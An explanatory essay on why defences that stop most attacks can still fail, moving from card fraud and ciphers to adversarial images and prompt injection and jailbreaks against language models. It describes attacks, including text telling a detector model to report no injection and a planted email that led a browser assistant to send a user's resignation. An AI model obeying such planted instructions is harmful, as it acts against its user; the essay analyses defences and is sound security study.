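A defence that stops 99 per cent of attacks sounds strong. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a defence stops 99 per cent of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent over 100 attempts and 99 per cent over 500. To keep that chance to 1 per cent over 500 attempts, the defence would have to stop all but about one attempt in 50,000.

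These figures can be much too high. If a filter always treats the same message the same way and blocks it the first time, it will block it all 100 times an attacker sends it. Or suppose one attacker in 100 knows a trick that always works and the other 99 know nothing useful. The average success rate is still 1 per cent, but an attacker picked at random has only a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, however often he tries.

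Failure rates measured by random testing can also be much too low, because attackers learn from their failed attempts. A bicycle lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations. On a badly made one, a thief can feel each dial catch when it reaches the right digit, so he can solve the dials one at a time, in at most 40 tries. Testers who spin the dials at random would miss this weakness and report that the lock resists 99.99 per cent of attempts.

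### Layers, and what they have in common

Engineers often respond to an imperfect defence by adding another behind it. If three layers each miss 1 per cent of attacks and fail independently, together they would miss one in a million (0.01³).

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, compared such layers to slices of Swiss cheese. In his model, each slice is a defence, and its holes are weaknesses that open, close and move. An accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. Some holes come from slips by the people doing the work. Others come from what Reason called latent conditions, such as poor design or too few staff, which can exist for years before they contribute to an accident. The vincristine lapses that Franklin and colleagues found in hospital reports were holes in one slice that another slice covered.

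A latent condition can weaken several layers of defence at once. On a night when a ward is short of nurses, the double check and the rule about keeping two drugs apart may both lapse. Suppose that each of three layers misses 1 per cent of attacks, but half of each layer's misses are attacks that all three miss. Then at least one attack in 200 gets through, 5,000 times the one in a million expected if the layers failed independently.

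Layered defenses are weaker against an adversary. If three independent layers each let through about 1 in 100 attempts, getting past all three by chance takes about a million attempts. An adversary who can tell which layer stopped him, and can keep the part of his attack that worked, may need about 100 attempts per layer, or 300 in all. He can then reuse and publish the successful input, and the layers will stop none of the copies until someone changes a layer.

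Defences for AI models can share a weakness with the models they protect. In prompt injection, someone places text in material that a model reads, and the model follows that text as an instruction. A common proposal is to have another model check the text first. In *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022), Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, quotes a counter-attack by Marco Bueno. The attack text contains instructions for what the main model should output, followed by an instruction for the detector to report that no injection took place. Both layers are language models, so the same text can work on both.

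### Is 99 per cent a failing grade?

Willison has made the best-known case against accepting partial defences of this kind. He wrote in 2022 that in security "a solution that works 99% of the time is no good", and Willison (2025) answered people who say that no security fix is ever perfect. The argument has four steps:

1. It is reasonable to expect a security fix to work every time when someone applies it correctly.
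2. Such fixes exist. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection completely, and a programmer who forgets one can add it and be fully protected again.
3. Attackers look for whatever gap remains. If defences against SQL injection were only 99 per cent effective, no system built on such a database would be safe.
4. A defence that works 99 per cent of the time therefore fails as a security fix.

The second step is true of SQL injection, but it does not show that every class of flaw has such a fix. Programmers who maintain old C code have no equivalent fix they can adopt quickly. The argument depends most on the third step, which assumes that an attacker can keep trying with little effort and that one success does serious damage. If both are true, the conclusion follows. But it concerns only what deserves to be called a fix, and a measure that falls short of that can still be worth having.

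Willison accepts some of this. In 2022 he allowed that a 95 per cent defence may be good enough for some applications, for instance where a malicious user only gets a strange answer in private. Willison (2026) discusses a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. The rule of three puts the success rate of such attempts below about 1 in 2,000. But people averaged only three attempts each, too few to search thoroughly for an attack that works. Willison agreed that these attacks had become much harder, but still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

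### When a partial defence is enough

A defence that sometimes fails can still deter attackers by making attacks unprofitable. If an attempt costs £2 and succeeds 1 per cent of the time, a success costs £200 on average, so a thief who wants money will leave a £150 prize alone. At the same cost per attempt, deterring a thief from a £50,000 prize would take a defence that stops more than 99.996 per cent of attempts. This deterrent works only if each attempt costs the attacker money and the attacker can't reuse a success. If the same trick then works on 1,000 other targets, the average cost falls to 20p per target. The deterrent also doesn't work on someone who wants to do harm and doesn't mind losing money.

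Defenders can also cap the damage. Sullivan explains in *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards* that card issuers limit the size of a single payment and the number and value of payments in a day. The cap has to hold even when the fraud check has failed. The harm also has to be something that someone can limit or repay, as when a bank refunds £300. A leaked medical record doesn't meet this condition because the hospital can't take it back.

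Limiting the loss from each attack does not limit total losses, because attackers can find more victims. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banks' trade body, covers remote purchase fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen card details online, by phone or by post. The average loss per case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, partly because of extra identity checks. Over the same period, criminals found more victims and the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, so total losses hardly changed.

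Detecting failed attempts can let a defender stop an attacker before repeated tries are likely to succeed. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so anyone who could try them all would find the right one. But a bank usually blocks a card after three wrong entries, so a thief who guesses at random has a 0.03 per cent chance. For this to work, the defender has to notice failures, connect them to one attacker and act before the next attempt. A thief with 1,000 stolen cards can make three guesses on each, which gives him about a 26 per cent chance of guessing at least one PIN, and more if some customers chose common PINs such as 1234. Detection fails completely if the attacker can practise on his own copy of the defence, because the defender can't see those attempts.

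Much everyday security is managed risk. Manufacturers in the United States sell safes rated TL-15, which means that testers with ordinary tools failed to open the door in 15 minutes of work. The buyer also needs an alarm, and a guard who arrives within that time. A spam filter that misses 1 per cent of junk mail is good, since each miss wastes a few seconds of the reader's time, but it is a poor defence against a single forged invoice sent to a company's accounts department. Stricter filtering can also block legitimate content. Willison recalls that early web forums blocked malicious code by deleting anything that looked like an HTML tag, the markup used to build web pages, so nobody could discuss HTML on them.

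Banks stop far less than 99 per cent of fraud. According to UK Finance, they stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, yet card fraud came to only about 5.7p for every £100 spent, which the business can absorb. Tolerating fraud in this way works only if the losses are small relative to the value of the service, someone measures them, and someone can afford to pay for them. It works less well if the people who choose the defences don't bear the losses. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration to Chip Cards*, calculates that remote debit-card fraud on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks in the United States cost merchants 13.4 cents per $100 and card issuers about 4 cents in 2021.

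### Possible in principle, too expensive in practice

Cryptography falls between a fix that makes an attack impossible and a filter that usually works. Anyone can break an ordinary cipher by trying every key, but a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A billion computers each testing a billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

The older American standard, DES, had 56-bit keys, so there were about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second. It could test every key in nine days, and it won a public codebreaking contest in under three days.

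Both ciphers rely on the amount of work needed to break them, so in a sense both only create friction. The difference is the size of the margin and how easily the defender can increase it. Each extra bit of key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the user's. The 72 bits between the two key lengths multiply the search by about 5 × 10²¹, so even a computer a million times faster would not help much. If a filter misses 1 per cent of attacks, a tenfold improvement makes the attacker's search only ten times as long and may take the defender a year of research.

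The margin depends on the assumption that nobody has a method much faster than trying keys. No one has proved this for any cipher in common use. The evidence for it is that many capable people have searched publicly for such a method for decades without finding one. Herley would rightly point out that failed attacks can't establish security. But cryptographers state the assumption precisely, and thousands of systems share it, so many people have reason to test it. Cryptographers can also prepare for the assumption to fail. A large quantum computer could break the public-key methods that most websites have used, and NIST, the US standards institute, published replacements in August 2024, before anyone had built such a machine.

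An attack that defeats a defence with a few days of computing is different in kind from a theoretical attack that would take trillions of years, because an attacker can rent that much computing. If the computing also produces something he can copy, he has to pay for it only once.

### Where card fraud went

Criminals rarely try to break a good cipher when they can go round it. Payment cards show this on a national scale.

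A magnetic stripe holds a verification code that never changes, so a criminal who copies the stripe has a working card. A chip uses a secret key to calculate a new code for each payment from the card's details and a number specific to the transaction. The issuer rejects any code it has already received, so a recording of an old payment is useless. Early French chips used a fixed code, which let criminals reprogram cards so that some payments went through with any PIN.

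Britain introduced chip cards with PINs between October 2003 and early 2006. The table shows losses on British cards in millions of pounds, not adjusted for inflation. The 2004 figures come from Electronic Payments International, those for 2006 to 2010 from PYMNTS, and the later ones from UK Finance.

| Year | Counterfeit cards | Remote purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 129.7 | 150.8 |
| 2006 | 98.6 | 212.7 |
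| 2008 | 169.8 | 328.4 |
| 2010 | 47.6 | 226.9 |
| 2018 | 16.3 | 506.4 |
| 2025 | 4.7 | 423.5 |

Counterfeit losses fell by 96 per cent over the whole period, but they rose sharply between 2006 and 2008. The new cards still carried a stripe for use in older machines, which criminals copied, using the copies in countries without chip terminals. Inside Britain, counterfeit losses fell from £46 million in 2006 to £17 million in 2010, according to *Chip-and-PIN* (King, 2012). The total fell steeply only after other countries had also installed chip terminals.

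A chip does not protect a card number that a customer types into a website, and losses from this kind of fraud more than doubled between 2004 and 2008. Displacement probably explains only part of the increase. American Banker's *Losses Mount As Fraudsters Evade UK Chip Card Protections* reports that British web shopping grew from £3.5 billion in 2000 to £34 billion in 2007, so remote fraud could have risen a lot without any criminal changing methods. Retailers later added a password step to online payments, which helped reduce losses for a few years.

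The United States adopted chip cards later. Chip payments made up 3.2 per cent of the value of in-person card payments in 2015 and 26.4 per cent in 2016. Over that year, fraud on in-person payments fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, while fraud on remote payments rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018, *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, Federal Reserve). Total card fraud barely changed as a share of spending, from 13.55 to 13.46 cents per $100.

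Hayashi, however, measured remote fraud on American debit cards as a share of the value of remote payments, which allows for the growth of online shopping. On the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, the rate rose from 14.3 to 16.9 cents per $100 in the two years before the change and by less than 2 cents in the two years after it. She suggests that criminals had little reason to move, because American cards still had stripes and often needed no PIN, and that online sellers already had better defences than European sellers had a decade earlier. Her figures leave out credit cards, so they don't contradict the Federal Reserve's totals, but they do show that displacement is not automatic, since it depends on how well the old route is closed and how easy the next one is.

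The chip on a payment card comes close to fixing the whole class of fraud that uses copied card data at terminals that require the chip. A bank could accurately claim this while its customers still lost as much money as before, because criminals can switch to other kinds of fraud. For example, online payments now often require a one-time code that the bank sends to the customer's phone, and UK Finance reports that criminals increasingly trick customers into revealing these codes.

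## Has any defence stopped machine-learning models from being fooled?

One defence provably stops an attacker from fooling an image classifier, but it covers only very small changes to a picture. Nobody has a comparable defence for language models, though developers have made some of them much harder to fool since 2024. Experts disagree about how far that improvement can go.

### Pictures that fool a classifier

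An image classifier is a program that learns from many labelled examples to give a picture a label, such as "cat" or "bus". In December 2013 Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, and colleagues reported that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that a person saw no difference. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. An altered picture often fooled a second classifier that had learned from different examples, so an attacker could test pictures on his own classifier before using them against someone else's.

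A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published the best-known example. A classifier labelled a photograph of a panda correctly, with 57.7 per cent confidence. After they added a faint pattern to the photograph, the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence, although the picture still plainly showed a panda.

They explained the effect with a sum. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each brightness value in a picture by a weight and adds up the results, and a positive total means "cat". A typical input photograph has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in all. Let every weight be 0.01 or −0.01, and let brightness run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. An attacker who shifts every value by one step in the direction that lowers the total reduces it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. Random shifts of the same size would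 mostly cancel, typically moving the total by about 0.015. The attacker's shifts therefore move the total nearly 400 times as far. Real classifiers are more complicated than one sum, but the example shows how a program can cope very well with random noise and still fail whenever an attacker wants it to.

### Defences that failed a second test

In 2015 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, which trains a second classifier on the probabilities produced by the first. In one of their tests it cut the success rate of attacks from 95 per cent to below 0.5 per cent. The next year Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed attacks specifically for this defence that succeeded every time.

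In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Attackers usually find a change that fools a classifier by measuring how its output responds to tiny adjustments to the picture. Seven of the nine defences made that response jagged or misleading, so the usual search failed even though pictures that fooled the classifier still existed. The team defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

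By 2020 many designers had tried to follow the advice to test against attackers who know the defence. Florian Tramèr and colleagues retested 13 newer defences and defeated all of them. They had picked the 13 to show a range of designs, so their result does not give a failure rate for the field. Athalye's team had tested one conference's defences of a given type without choosing among them, so its figure of seven out of nine is better evidence of how common the problem was.

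### Training on the worst case

The two defences that survived in 2018 both used adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from altered pictures as well as ordinary ones. Aleksander Madry and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had put the method in its usual form the year before:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label and θ stands for all the classifier's weights. The attacker may add any change δ within a fixed limit, and L measures the classifier's error on the changed picture. Suppose the attacker can make only two changes to a picture, and the error is 0.1 on the original, 0.3 after one change and 2.0 after the other. Ordinary training tries to reduce the 0.1, while adversarial training tries to reduce the 2.0, the largest error the attacker can cause.

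Nobody can calculate that maximum exactly for a real picture. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. Each picture has 3,072 values, and the attacker may usually move every value by up to eight brightness steps in either direction. That allows up to 17³⁰⁷² versions of one picture, which is too many to check, so training uses a quick search for a bad version. If the search misses the worst one, the classifier may never learn to resist it.

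Researchers measure a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier still labels correctly after a set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnail images, Madry's team reported about 46 per cent, against 87 per cent on unaltered pictures. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record to about 74 per cent, with 94 per cent on unaltered pictures. After a decade of work, the best robust classifier still mislabelled about one altered picture in four. Its designers had also given up some ordinary accuracy, since classifiers not designed for robustness label more than 99 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly.

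Even the 74 per cent figure is an upper limit, because a stronger attack could only lower it. Bartoldson's team projected that robust accuracy would level off at around 90 per cent, however much computing power developers used. Adversarial training is a useful mitigation that has held up far better than its early rivals, but it has not removed the failure.

### A guarantee with a radius

In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, at Carnegie Mellon University, proved a guarantee for a method called randomised smoothing. A program makes many copies of a picture and adds different random noise to each. The classifier labels every copy, and the program chooses the most common label.

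Suppose there are only two labels, "cat" and "not cat". An attacker can't change the winning label unless the change to the picture is at least as long as

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The strength of the noise is σ, and p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99 per cent of a bell curve lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each brightness value.

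The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and an attacker who changes the picture moves the whole cloud. A classifier that labels 99 per cent of the cloud "cat" is easiest to fool if the boundary between its two labels is flat, because the attacker can move the cloud straight towards it. That boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from the cloud's centre, a distance of 1.16. After a move of 0.5, at least 91 per cent of the copies are still on the "cat" side, and after a move of 1.0 at least 63 per cent are. The share cannot fall to half, and the vote cannot change, until the move reaches 1.16.

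The program has to estimate p from a sample. By the rule of three, if 300 noisy copies are all classified as "cat", p is at least 99 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Doubling the radius at the same noise level would take about 1.8 million copies, all classified as "cat". The designer could use stronger noise instead, but this obscures the picture and causes more mistakes.

Smoothing fixes the class of failures in which a change shorter than R alters the label of a given picture. Such a change can alter the label only if the sample gave a misleading value of p, and the chance of that is small. The protection needs no upkeep while the classifier stays the same, and it holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier, because the theorem covers every change within the radius.

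### What the radius leaves out

A change of length 1.16 is very small. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a photograph, it moves each value by less than one brightness step. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of length √3, or about 1.73, so the guarantee does not cover it. The guarantee also holds whether or not the label is right. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct label for 49 per cent of the pictures against changes no longer than 0.5.

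Real attackers do not have to keep their changes invisible. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier mistook it for a speed-limit sign in about 85 per cent of the video frames filmed from a moving car. A driver would have seen the stickers and still stopped. Justin Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that much of the research assumed attackers who make only tiny changes, although few real attackers are restricted in this way. For example, someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can take a different photograph.

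Users want protection against every picture that a person would label correctly and the classifier would not. Nobody can define that class mathematically, so nobody can prove a theorem about it. Smoothing completely fixes a narrower class of failures but does very little about the wider class that users care about.

A small change to text is hard even to define, because deleting "not" from an order reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning the same.

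### Language models repeat the history

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions planted in the material they read. Attackers try to get round the first kind of training with jailbreaks and the second with prompt injection. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions published a retest of 12 defences against these attacks, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025). They defeated most of the 12 more than 90 per cent of the time, although the original designers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

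The gap arose mainly because many designers had tested their defence only against a fixed list of old attacks, which could not adjust to it. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research ten years earlier. Good tests are also harder to run on language models. A program that needs little computing power can find images that fool a classifier better than any person can, but skilled people still outdo such programs against language models, and their time is expensive. The team tested each defence by itself, so their success rates don't show how well a product with several layers of defence would do.

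### How much harder have attacks become?

The best evidence of progress comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models before and after release. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI describes how its testers tried to find a universal jailbreak in two leading systems released six months apart. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests, in this case about biological weapons and similar misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to find one in the first system and more than 7 hours in the second, about 40 times as long.

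That figure measures expert working time for one pair of systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. It doesn't measure whether the answers were accurate or whether a beginner could have used them. The expert found and used an already public weakness in the first system, but had to invent a new attack for the second. If someone published that attack, the next person might need only minutes, until the developer blocked it.

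AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Safeguards improved more slowly outside biology, and more slowly still for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter. More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the models in a public contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI's explanation is that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into it, which is encouraging because it means developers can improve protection by working harder on it. But in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours an expert needs to break a system may not remain a good measure of how difficult it is to break.

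FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measures how hard a model is to jailbreak by how many dollars it takes to find a universal jailbreak. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports the results of running 1,500 attacks, built from publicly documented techniques, against each of four models. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so it put the cost for those models above $14,200. It calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling", and the weaker models had failed against attacks that other developers already knew how to stop.

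By the rule of three, no success in 1,500 attempts means fewer than about 1 in 500 attacks of that kind would be a universal jailbreak. This is very little evidence about other kinds of attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood the attempts, to help with cyberattacks.

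### What the developers' figures measure

AI companies publish a document called a system card when they release a model, and some cards now report how often prompt injection attacks succeed. Anthropic's are the most detailed. The same model can look nearly immune or badly exposed, depending on what the percentage measures.

VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts to fool Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card came out in February 2026, succeeded in a restricted coding task. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases, or 57.1 per cent with added safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some of the test tasks were probably much harder to attack than others.

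The most widely quoted figures, from July 2026, are for Claude Opus 5. The security company Gray Swan tests models with attacks it collects in public contests. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that Gray Swan's test used 1,130 different attacks in 28 scenarios. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's card, including those for rival models. The table shows these figures beside the others from Anthropic's cards. The coding figures for Opus 4.8 come from a VentureBeat article.

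| Model | Setting | What the figure counts | Without added safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Success by the 200th attempt | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | Success on one attempt | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's mixed test | Success within 15 attempts | 5.5% | – |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's mixed test | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% | – |
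| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's mixed test | Success within 15 attempts | 20.0% | – |
| Opus 5 | Browser | Attacks that succeed; with safeguards, scenarios with any success | 3.70% | 0 of 129 |

Only the three rows for Gray Swan's mixed test are comparable with one another. They show improvement from one model to the next and a tenfold gap between companies. Opus 4.8's 7.03 per cent in coding does not establish a decline from Opus 4.6's zero, because the later test used an attacker that adapts to the model, and the coding tasks were probably different too.

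Even at the best single-attempt rate, 0.2 per cent for Opus 5, about 2,000 attacks would succeed if criminals planted a million. Gray Swan's attacks predate the model, so they were not tailored to its weaknesses, and a determined attacker might do better.

OpenAI reports its results as robustness, the share of attacks that fail. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the October 2026 figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99 per cent against direct attacks and 97.13 per cent against indirect ones. In a direct attack the user types the hostile text, while in an indirect attack it sits in a web page or email that the model reads. Indirect attacks succeeded almost 300 times as often as direct ones, and they are the kind that threatens an assistant working through someone's inbox.

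Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a test by the network company Cisco that compared single requests with longer exchanges in which the attacker could respond to a refusal. In the longer exchanges, Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate rose from about 18 to 73 per cent, and that of the Claude models rose from low single figures to between 11 and 16 per cent. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single requests but had the lowest failure rate of all in conversation, about 8 per cent. A buyer who looked only at the single-request scores could have chosen a model that did worse in conversation. Cisco sells security products for AI, so it has an interest in alarming results, but that interest would not easily explain the change in ranking.

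iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's latest independent figures for how often prompt injection succeeds within 15 attacks. The rates range from 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also covers a public contest in November 2026, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models' safeguards. About 2.8 per cent of the attempts succeeded, but this average is a poor guide to the most skilled attackers, because only 1,179 participants, roughly a quarter, succeeded even once.

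### Will continued hardening be enough?

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams against people (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). In one of the company's tests of Atlas, its AI-assisted web browser, a user asked the assistant to write an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

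OpenAI is nevertheless optimistic about reducing the risk. It has trained a model to look for attacks on its browser assistant. Whenever this attacker finds a new kind, the company retrains the assistant to resist it and improves the surrounding safeguards. The procedure closely resembles Madry's formula, in that the attacker searches for the maximum and the retraining reduces it. It also has the same weakness, because the assistant learns only from what the attacker finds. However, OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the assistant's private reasoning.

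*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports a small test in which training on more attacks left AI agents easier to hijack. One possible reason is that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. A developer who counts the attacks found may therefore be counting instances of a class it has already covered.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on 129 browser scenarios in which no attack succeeded. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3 per cent of similar scenarios. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* treated an earlier 1 per cent success rate for browser attacks as a meaningful risk, which seems the better reading of such a number.

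The optimists' better argument is that attacks are succeeding less often. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the success rate for a single attempt fell from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent, a factor of 2.5. Eight or nine more improvements of that size would bring it to about one in a million. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved much more slowly. Whether one in a million would be enough depends on how many attempts attackers can make and what a success is worth to them.

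AISI makes a more modest case for hardening. Models with a given capability become cheaper to build each year, so dangerous abilities will eventually reach systems with poor safeguards. Strong defences on the leading models can delay that and give governments and companies time to prepare. On this view, a safeguard can be worth building even if everyone expects it to fail eventually.

### Proofs that no filter can be complete

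Some researchers think they can show that no amount of hardening will produce a complete defence. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST. The proof builds on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev treats an AI model's guardrails as a similar finite set of rules, and concludes that some prompt will always get past them.

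That conclusion depends on the model accepting open-ended language and giving useful answers to it, not just on the set of rules being finite. A guardrail that refuses every request is a single rule, and no prompt gets past it. The parameterised query is also finite, and it safely handles unlimited kinds of input. The result is therefore about a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

A real model accepts only prompts up to a certain length, so the number of prompts is finite and someone could in principle check them all. This is impossible in practice, because there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000.

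More importantly, a successful prompt can exist without an attacker being able to find it. Every 128-bit cipher has a key that opens it, but the cipher is still considered secure because the search would take trillions of years. Vassilev's proof contains no method for finding the prompt, so it can't settle whether hardening will suffice. He concludes that developers should keep looking for attacks and blocking them until finding a new one costs more than attackers can spend. So far, testers have measured the effort in hours and the cost in thousands of dollars, far less than a search for a cipher key would require.

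A simpler argument seems stronger than the one from Gödel. Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts that are not in the text. A safety officer and a poisoner can ask the same question about a toxic gas in the same words, and a filter given only those words must either allow both requests or block both. Prompt injection poses a similar problem. If a user tells an assistant to do what her manager asks in an email, the assistant has to follow instructions in the email, and a good forgery may look exactly like a real one. Better filters can't remove these errors, but information from outside the text can, such as proof of who sent the email. AISI suggests that subjects with few innocent uses may be easier to defend without obstructing honest users.

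Nic Ford, Justin Gilmer and colleagues used a geometric argument in 2019 to show that an image classifier with a low error rate under random noise still has mistakes close by. If a classifier mislabels 1 per cent of the noisy copies of a photograph, with σ = 0.5, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 1.16 of a mislabelled one, by the same calculation that gave the smoothing radius. That is tiny compared with the distance of about 194 between a 150,528-value photograph and a typical noisy copy of it. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only raises the 1.16 to about 2.4. A classifier must therefore be almost perfect under noise before its nearest mistakes are far away. This does not mean that adversarial examples are inevitable, because the argument assumes that the classifier still makes some mistakes.

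### Does human perception show that robustness is possible?

People aren't fooled by the faint pattern that makes a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. The human brain can resist such changes, which is a good reason to think these failures are avoidable in principle.

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures to fool a classifier, replaced the true labels with the classifier's wrong ones, and trained a new classifier on the result. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to people, yet the new classifier did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. The faint patterns added to the pictures evidently carry real information about what a picture shows, which classifiers use and people do not. A classifier that relied only on what people can see should be harder to fool, but it would ignore clues that help it on ordinary pictures. This is consistent with the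 loss of accuracy that comes with adversarial training.

Human robustness has limits too. When Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second, they made more mistakes. In a small trial, Bartoldson's team showed people pictures that had fooled the team's best classifier, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90 per cent, because some of the alterations had changed what the picture showed. People have also never been tested as thoroughly as classifiers, because nobody can copy a brain, measure how it responds to each adjustment and run the search a million times. People may therefore have adversarial examples that nobody has had the means to find.

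The comparison with people is less encouraging for language. People fell for planted instructions before models did, for example when bank customers read out their one-time codes to fraudulent callers. A model is also more vulnerable than a workforce in one respect, because a prompt that works on one copy is likely to work on millions, while a story that deceives one employee may not deceive the next. Companies have never relied on staff to detect every fraud, and they also limit how much money a deceived employee can send.

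## Can an AI system be designed so that fooling the model does little harm?

Designers can assume that someone will eventually fool the language model and use ordinary software to restrict what it can then do, much as a company limits the harm a deceived employee can cause. This can rule out some harmful actions, but it makes the system less useful, and the model's answers can still be wrong or dangerous.

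Suppose Anna has an AI assistant that can read and send email from her account. She asks it to find Ben's new address in her latest email and send him the agenda for tomorrow's meeting. The email is from a supplier whose account an attacker has taken over, and the attacker has planted instructions in it. If the assistant follows those instructions and has no limits on what it can do, it could send Anna's contracts to a stranger, delete a warning from her bank, or ask a colleague in her name to approve a payment.

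### Why the SQL fix may have no equivalent

In December 2025 David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre set out why he doubts that anyone will fix prompt injection in the way programmers fixed SQL injection:

1. A database handles commands and data differently.
2. Parameterised queries work because they enforce that difference, whatever a visitor types.
3. A language model has no such difference to enforce. It receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next.
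4. The same kind of fix may therefore never exist, and designers should reduce the likelihood and the impact of attacks instead.

He adds that if a system can't tolerate the risk that remains, a language model may be the wrong tool for the job.

The third step can be tested. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev and colleagues (2024) examined nine leading models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data. They tried rewording the prompts, optimising them automatically and training the models further, but none of these methods produced a model that separated the two reliably and was still very useful.

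*ASIDE* (2025) describes a change to the model's design that marks each token as instruction or data. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and ASIDE rotates the embeddings of the tokens that count as data. If an embedding had only two numbers and the rotation were a quarter turn, a token represented as (3, 1) in an instruction would become (−1, 3) in data. To measure the effect of the design itself, the researchers trained their models on ordinary examples without attacks.

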